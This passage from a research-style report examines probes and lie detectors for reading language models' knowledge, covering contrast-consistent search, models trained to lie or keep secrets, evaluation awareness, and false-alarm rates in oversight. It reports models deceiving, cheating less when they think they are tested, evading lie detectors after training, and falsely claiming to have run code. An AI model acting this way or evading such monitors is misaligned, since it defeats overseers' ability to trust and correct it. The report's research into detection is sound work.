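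The method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, contrast-consistent search, avoids human labels when fitting the probe. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, x+ ending in "Yes" and x− ending in "No". Since the probe could simply read the last word, the method first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(x+) or p(x−). The fitting procedure minimises the average over all questions of

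loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only when at least one of them is close to zero, so the probe can't get a low loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement. The table shows the loss for "Cats are mammals" and its negation.

| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
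| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the method's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires labels, although they describe a way to avoid this in principle. The table also shows why the probabilities aren't the model's degrees of belief. As *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out, changing a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always reduces its loss, however unsure the model is.

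Averaged over five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. The method did much worse when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations. Their probes consistently reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

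### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found knowledge. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now set p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The loss is

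(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0,

because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. No probe can do better than this, and it has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could read such a feature from a real model, or that fitting the probe would find it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

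They then replaced the random words with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles a human simulator, but the prompt had also told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only detect whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, rather than represent Alice's opinion.

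Another experiment avoids the matching-word explanation. The prompt shows Alice sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always mislabels texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gives no opinion on the text being tested. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, but those same probes did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so chance determined whether the method found the correct topic or Alice's answer.

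Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they add more consistency rules, because a character's beliefs or a human overseer's conclusions can be as consistent as the model's own beliefs. Two other methods that ignore consistency and look for the most prominent difference between the texts were less affected by Alice's dislike of capitalism. But "Banana" and "Shed" misled them too, so they aren't safer in general.

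### Attempts to repair the method

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. It proposes normalising clusters of examples separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form two clusters, this should remove the difference between them. It is less clear how the method could separate the model's view from a character's, because both would concern the same question.

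Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a check on how the probe handles negation. They say that their aim was to evaluate the probe's consistency, not to make it more accurate. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, often by adding or removing "not", and appended "Yes" and "No" to each. One of their measures is a contradiction index,

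CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no).

Suppose the probe gives "yes" probabilities of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and "no" probabilities of 0.08 and 0.86. The index is then 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If the "yes" probabilities are instead high for both statements, at 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while rephrasing the pairs changed it by only 0.07. This suggests that the probe was responding to negation and not just to small changes in wording, though the figures cover only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate.

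A low index still doesn't show whose view the probe reads. A probe that consistently agreed with the harmful statements, with "yes" probabilities of 0.14 for the safe statement and 0.91 for the harmful one, would also have an index of about 0.20. Even a probe that detected only the word "not" could have an index of zero, although readers could detect this from its accuracy, which would be near chance because "not" appears in about half of both the safe and the harmful statements.

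### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Probes fitted with labels have given more encouraging results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. The wrong answers follow rules. For example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

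They fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer is correct, and tested them on Bob's. The probes in the middle layers mostly still read the correct answer. The probes in later layers sometimes read the model's wrong answer instead, much as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes did.

Like Garg, Mallen and colleagues scored probes by the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that they recovered. Their floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers identifies the truth, and their ceiling is how well a probe trained on the correct answers identifies it in Alice's prompts. In the most demanding test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. Without the change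 in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's. The method's main advantage was supposed to be that it needs no labels, so it can be fitted on cases that nobody can label. Here, including those cases made it much worse.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without recovering the right answer. They recorded probe readings at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new set of readings departed from that pattern. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector may have been responding partly to Bob's name, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the detector did worse on the three datasets where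 the models hadn't properly learned Bob's mistakes.

These experiments show that a probe can read something other than what the model is about to say. They are weaker evidence that it would be a direct translator in the vault, because people know the answers to all of these questions, so a probe that read what a well-informed person would say could have done equally well. The success on harder questions suggests that the probe isn't simulating someone who can answer only the easy ones, but it could still be simulating an expert.

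### Secrets that a model uses and denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created the Taboo and Secret Side Constraint models described in the previous section. They also created a third family, User Gender, which acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it, much as Gender Secret does. The models' behaviour showed that they had learned their secrets. When asked to give hints about a word of its choice, the Taboo model gave hints about its secret word. The gender models answered two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well on such tasks as models that had not been trained on the secret but had it in their prompt.

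Cywiński and colleagues then gave another model, the auditor, the results of various techniques and asked it to guess the secret. The most effective techniques used only text. One started the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. Techniques that read the model's activations also helped the auditor, but less.

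The auditor had an easier task than an overseer would, because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. In the gender case, it only had to choose between two options. The researchers also knew the secret and had behavioural evidence that the model used it, so they could tell which guesses were right.

The same is true of the Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied, although their secrets came from the developers' censorship. The researchers compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data detected false answers about as well as the censored model did when asked to judge its own answers. Prompting without the chat format was among the most reliable ways to get true answers, but no technique removed all the false ones.

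One successful prompt asked the model to complete an article comparing a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". The model's text for the "Unbiased AI" contained more correct facts. But the model was still writing for a character, and the researchers could trust the facts only because they could check them. On a question nobody can answer, the same prompt might produce the model's own view or its idea of what people would consider unbiased.

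### Whether causal tests can identify the model's own view

Steering and ablation can show that the vault's AI system uses a particular reading, but it would probably use both where the diamond is and what people will conclude about it. It needs to track the diamond to predict the video, and it has reason to represent people's conclusions because it chooses actions by whether people will approve of the result. Steering either representation could change its plans. Either could also pass a test of later reasoning, since what people believe about the diamond affects whether they call the police or claim on their insurance.

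The order in which the predictor works things out doesn't reliably show whether a reporter is a human simulator either. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that depend on what the predictor computes last, because a human simulator needs the finished video, whereas the predictor must usually work out what happened to the diamond before it can predict the video. But if a thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice, the predictor can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief takes it.

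A better test would use consequences that depend on the diamond but not on what anyone thinks. Suppose researchers steer a reading from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone" without changing the predicted video. If the reading is about the diamond, the model should predict less weight on the pedestal and no reaction from guards who see only the video. If it is about what people will conclude, the model should predict that the guards react and the weight stays the same. Nobody needs to know whether the diamond is there to run this test, but the model must be able to predict weights and guards' reactions as well as video, and researchers must know which consequences depend on which fact. They know this for diamonds, but may not for a concept that only the model has.

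Researchers could also test the reporter on past cases in which people were fooled and later found out, such as a fake diamond that passed every inspection until a jeweller tested it. They would give the reporter only the evidence available before the jeweller's test. If it answered "fake", it could not be simulating the people who were fooled, but it might be simulating someone better informed, such as the jeweller. Somebody eventually resolved every case in such a test set, so the owners would have to assume that the reporter works the same way on a theft that nobody will ever discover.

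## Deciding how far oversight can rely on a probe

The vault's owners need a reporter that is accurate in the one case where nobody can check its answer. Most uses of a probe require less. An operator might use one to choose which of a deployed model's messages a person should review, or an auditor might use one to look for hidden goals before a model's release. Developers might reward answers that a probe reads as honest. A safety team might also cite a probe's readings as evidence that a model is hiding nothing, but a probe that is good enough for choosing messages to review may be nearly worthless for that purpose.

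### A weak hope and a strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector provides one useful signal among several, even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that it can support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, whether or not the model is honest. Their example is the claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of "self-exfiltrating", or copying itself out of its developer's control.

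Audits aim to prevent harm, so they may need only the weak hope to hold. A model might also have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, and even a perfect lie detector would miss that goal. The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous goals may need a plan that runs across many conversations, which a model could hardly follow without knowing about it. Evidence of belief would then help show whether a harmful action was a mistake that won't recur, which is hard to tell from behaviour alone. A model that acts harmfully and also believes it has a harmful goal will probably try again.

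Cooney and colleagues conclude that the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is far from achievable, mainly because detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later probes did much better on models trained to lie, but still missed some of them, so the result supports the weak hope more than the strong one.

### Seventy-three lies among ten thousand alarms

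Suppose an operator's detector catches 73% of lies, the corrected figure for the Apollo probe on role-play scenarios, and falsely flags 1% of honest messages. Its balanced accuracy is 86%. If one message in 10,000 is a lie, a million messages contain 100 lies and 999,900 honest messages, so

true alarms = 0.73 × 100 = 73,

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one flagged message in 138 is a lie. An operator who automatically blocked every flagged message would block about 10,000 honest ones to stop 73 lies. The detector is still a great help in choosing which messages to review. If each review takes a minute, a reviewer finds a lie every 2.3 hours on average by reading flagged messages, compared with every 167 hours by reading random ones.

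The same detector looks far better when lies are common, as they may be when auditors ask a suspect model about its goals.

| Share of messages that are lies | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,300 | 9,900 | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 73,000 | 9,000 | 89% |

When lies are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are lies. Even a detector that caught all 100 lies would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be lies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one honest message in 13,700. To show with 95% confidence that a detector had reached this rate, the operator would need to run it on roughly 41,000 honest messages without a single false alarm, because zero false alarms on n honest messages shows only that the true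 rate is below about 3/n.

Published results seldom show how far oversight can rely on a probe. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that detectors in real use need strict limits on false alarms, but they leave this to future work and rely mainly on AUROC. Hollinsworth and colleagues do report rates at a fixed threshold, for models that denied having been influenced by an answer key. On most of the larger models, their transformer probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and 0% to 7% of the honest answers. A 7% rate would produce 70,000 false alarms per million honest messages. Even if a probe flags no honest answers in a test of a few hundred questions, its true false-alarm rate could be 0.5% or more.

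### Probes that screen for misuse

Developers already run probes on live traffic to detect misuse, rather than lies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage defence. A probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and flags conversations related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether they are blocked.

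The probe comes first because it takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that a probe reuses features the model has already computed, whereas a text classifier has to process the full output with another model. The second stage filters out false alarms. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example above and kept 90% of the true ones, about 66 of the remaining 166 alarms would be lies. This works only if the second stage doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

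Anthropic also makes each false alarm less disruptive. On most interfaces, it sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses.

Using a probe to detect whether a conversation concerns hacking doesn't require a claim about what the model believes. People can check the result by reading the conversation. The probe is meant to detect the topic, which would be a confounder in a lie detector.

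### A high AUROC that hides missed lies

A probe for lies can score well overall and still fail on the cases that matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested a probe on two Llama models in scenarios where the prompt contained damaging information and a user asked about it. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on the 70-billion-parameter one. But most of the deceptive answers came from prompts that told the model to deceive. When the prompt gave no such instruction, the probe flagged only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive answers and 2% of the larger model's.

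The two results are compatible because unprompted lies were rare in the test set. They made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers in the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 in the larger. If a share u of the lies are unprompted, a probe that ranked every prompted lie correctly and guessed on the unprompted ones would score 1 − u/2, which is 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger. The probe's actual scores were close to these. In ordinary use, few operators tell a model to lie, so nearly all its lies would be unprompted, the kind the probe missed. At a catch rate of 2% to 9%, the million messages in the earlier example would yield between two and nine true alarms.

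According to the study, this is not strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies were subtle. They misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did. In one case, a religious leader asked a logistics system how safe its donation shipments were. Both the honest and the deceptive answer revealed that explosives had passed through undetected, and the probe gave the two nearly the same score.

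This defence of the probe is fair, but it gives an operator no reason to trust the probe. There is little reason for a lie detector to separate two answers that disclose the same fact, and some of the labels may be wrong, since the AI judge's labels matched people's on only 86% of a sample of answers. But a model that is hiding something may well leave facts out rather than state a falsehood, and nobody has shown that this probe would catch blunt lies that a model told unprompted.

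### Rewarding honesty in training

A developer could go further and use a lie detector to decide which answers to reward. The model may then learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when each outcome occurs.

They simulated two kinds of people who compare a truthful answer with a deceptive one. Cheap labellers are taken in by lies and tend to prefer them, whereas expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. A probe decides which answers go to the expensive labellers. A truthful answer is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe misses 2 points and a lie that it catches −1. The chance that the labels favour the lie is

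P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth)),

where R is the number of points. This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for one the probe catches.

The labels favour the lie in 73% of pairs where the probe misses it and 12% where the probe catches it, so with a probe that catches 57% of lies, they favour the lie in 0.43 × 73% + 0.57 × 12% ≈ 38% of pairs. Training on labels that mostly favour the truth can still produce a model that mostly lies. When Cundy and Gleave used such a probe and trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, 93% of its answers were lies. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, only 8% were. Deception rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once the catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%.

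A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also kept deception low, even when the probe caught only about 70% of lies. Training on fixed pairs of answers, without letting the model explore, kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a catch rate above 90% on relevant data, a strong penalty, little exploration and a separate monitor not used in training.

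*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* repeated the experiment on models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Replacing the expensive labellers with an automatic penalty for flagged answers made no statistically significant difference. The decline is encouraging, but 14% is still a lot of undetected deception, and part of the decline occurred because larger models were already more honest before the reinforcement learning began.

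The probe's training data seriously limited its practical use. When the researchers fitted probes on a different dataset and set them to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' honest answers as lies. A developer who automatically penalised flagged answers would therefore penalise many honest ones.

Training with a probe also makes its later readings harder to interpret. If developers have rewarded a model for answers that pass a probe, a clean reading from the same probe may mean that the model is honest or that training has produced dishonesty the probe doesn't detect. An auditor would need a different detector to tell which.

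### Whether a probe must pass a causal test

Probes easily pick up the wrong thing, so one could refuse to trust a belief probe until an intervention shows that the model uses what the probe reads. There are two main reasons to require this. First, if the model doesn't use what the probe reads, its behaviour can change while the reading stays the same. In the toy model, changing b reversed the answer but didn't change the reading of the probe (1, 0). Second, a probe that reads a confounder such as obedience works only until conditions change. If what the probe reads helps to produce the behaviour, there is at least some reason to expect the two to change together.

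Against this, one can argue that a monitor needs only a known error rate. Smith and colleagues point out that a "deception" feature would be useful even if it were a by-product of deceiving. They compare it to stress, which helps interrogators catch liars although people can lie without it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could flag answers that a model was likely to make up, but steering did not correct the answers in any of the seven models. A rule that required successful steering would have excluded these probes. The loss would have been small, because the models' own confidence in their answers detected errors as well or better in all but the smallest models. However, only the probes could give a warning before a model had written anything.

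Causal tests can also give the wrong result. The most accurate truth probes are often poor at steering the model, and pushing the model's activations along a probe's direction can flip answers by disrupting the model or changing some other feature.

These arguments lead to different conclusions for two uses of the same probe. First, suppose a company uses it to choose which of its bookkeeping assistant's messages to review. The company can have people label a fresh sample of messages every week. If a software update raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, the sample will reveal the increase even if nobody knows what the probe measures. A causal test would add little. It could even mislead the company, because a probe might pass a steering test on prompted lies and still miss unprompted ones.

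The company can't measure its catch rate so easily. If one message in 10,000 is a lie, it would have to label about a million randomly chosen messages to find a hundred lies. In practice it would have to plant lies, such as false payment reports in copies of real conversations, and hope that real ones look similar. It therefore knows the probe's false-alarm rate but not how many lies the probe misses. That is tolerable as long as nobody treats an unflagged message as verified.

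Now suppose a safety team uses the probe to argue that the assistant does not believe it has a hidden goal. The team has to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence. It can't collect labelled examples from a capable model that is hiding something, so it estimates the probe's error rates on other models trained to do so, and it needs a reason to think those rates apply to the assistant. Evidence that the assistant's planning uses the representation the probe reads is one such reason, so it is reasonable to require a causal test in this case.

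Even then, a causal test isn't sufficient, because in the vault example a representation of what the owners will conclude could also pass it. One failed steering attempt shouldn't be treated as conclusive either. The less able people are to keep measuring the probe's false alarms and misses in the conditions where they rely on it, the more they need to know about how the reading works.

### Reading whether a model thinks it is being tested

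Before releasing a model, developers now also check its activations for a belief, or something close to one, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass an audit and misbehave later. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses experiments that steered this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, then studied the effect of suppressing it.

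According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, 6.5% of the turns in its behavioural audit showed awareness in the activations alone, 0.8% in the text alone and 0.3% in both. Another 9.4% were unclear. If these readings are right, someone who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the clear cases.

It is hard to know whether a probe correctly reads a model's belief that it is being tested. Developers know which conversations are tests, but a probe fitted to separate tests from real use might detect artificial-looking text, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. It helps to suppress the reading by steering the model. If the model then behaves worse, the audit has probably overestimated how well it will behave in use. If its behaviour doesn't change, either its good behaviour doesn't depend on believing it is being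 tested, or the steering failed to change that belief.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, turns the activations at one token into a written description instead of a probe's single score. Anthropic used this method in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An AI investigator compared the descriptions with what the model had said, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. In one of these, an early version of the model claimed to have run two versions of a game-playing strategy against each other, although it could not run code. According to the description at that point, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

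Anyone who read the transcript could work out that the model had run nothing, so its activations might represent that fact even if the model didn't rely on it when it wrote the claim. The activations therefore look like evidence of a lie but may not be. Anthropic treated such findings as leads for people to review, which requires no more of them than the weak hope does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a more recent and stronger claim from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card, an AI judge interpreting the readings tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic had reported only modest effects for the earlier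 Claude Sonnet 5.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from a single task. The task would still make a good positive control, because a steering vector that really makes Fable 5.2 believe it is being tested should reduce cheating on this task without the added line.

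### What a clean reading adds to a safety argument

Suppose a safety team thinks there is a probability p that a model believes it has a harmful goal and would deny it. The team asks about the goal, the model denies having it, and the probe raises no alarm. If the probe misses a share m of such lies and falsely flags a share f of honest denials, the remaining probability is

P(hidden goal | no alarm) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

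With p = 20%, m = 27% and f = 1%, this is 0.054/(0.054 + 0.792), or about 6%. A catch rate of 80% would bring it below 5%, so a team that starts out fairly optimistic doesn't need a nearly perfect detector. A team that starts from p = 50% would need a catch rate of about 95%.

The calculation holds only if the catch rate applies to this particular lie. If the probe catches just 2% of lies of this type, the probability that the model has the goal falls from 20% to 19.8%. Asking more questions may not help, because a probe that misses one denial of the goal will probably miss the next for the same reason.

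Cooney and colleagues sketch what an argument of this kind would need and find several gaps. It is difficult to prove what a test model believes. A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector and make its lies easier to catch during the test than in real use. Test models may also have faced much less pressure to hide their lies than a leading model faces in training. Cooney and colleagues suggest contests in which one team trains models against the detector and another tries to catch them, but are unsure whether a fully satisfactory argument will ever be possible.

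Smith and colleagues conclude that someone must show that a detector works on strategic deception before a developer relies on it for a major step, such as pausing a model's deployment. Anthropic's current case for the safety of its models doesn't depend on a deception detector. It combines several lines of evidence, including how often a model can complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor detecting it. Activation readings are only part of one of these lines of evidence.

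### A checklist for each use

| Use | What the reading has to support | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Screening traffic for misuse | "This conversation is worth a closer look" | Error rates on current traffic and on known attacks, and a second check before anyone blocks a request |
| Flagging possible lies for review | "This message is more likely than most to be a lie" | A false-alarm rate from live traffic, catch rates for prompted and unprompted lies separately, and enough reviewers for the expected alarms |
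| Auditing a model before release | "This is a lead to investigate" | Tests on models with known hidden goals, honest answers on the same topics for comparison, and confirmation from behaviour |
| Steering test awareness in an audit | "The model would behave this way if it didn't think this was a test" | Random pushes for comparison, a check that the steered model is still competent, and a task where test awareness is known to change behaviour |
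| Rewarding honesty in training | "Answers that pass are mostly honest" | A catch rate above 90% and few false alarms on the training data itself, limits on how far the model can move from an honest one, and a separate detector for checking the result |
| Supporting a safety argument | "The model does not believe this" | Everything required for an audit, causal tests, consequences in later reasoning, and a catch rate that holds for models trained against the detector and for models that recognise the test |
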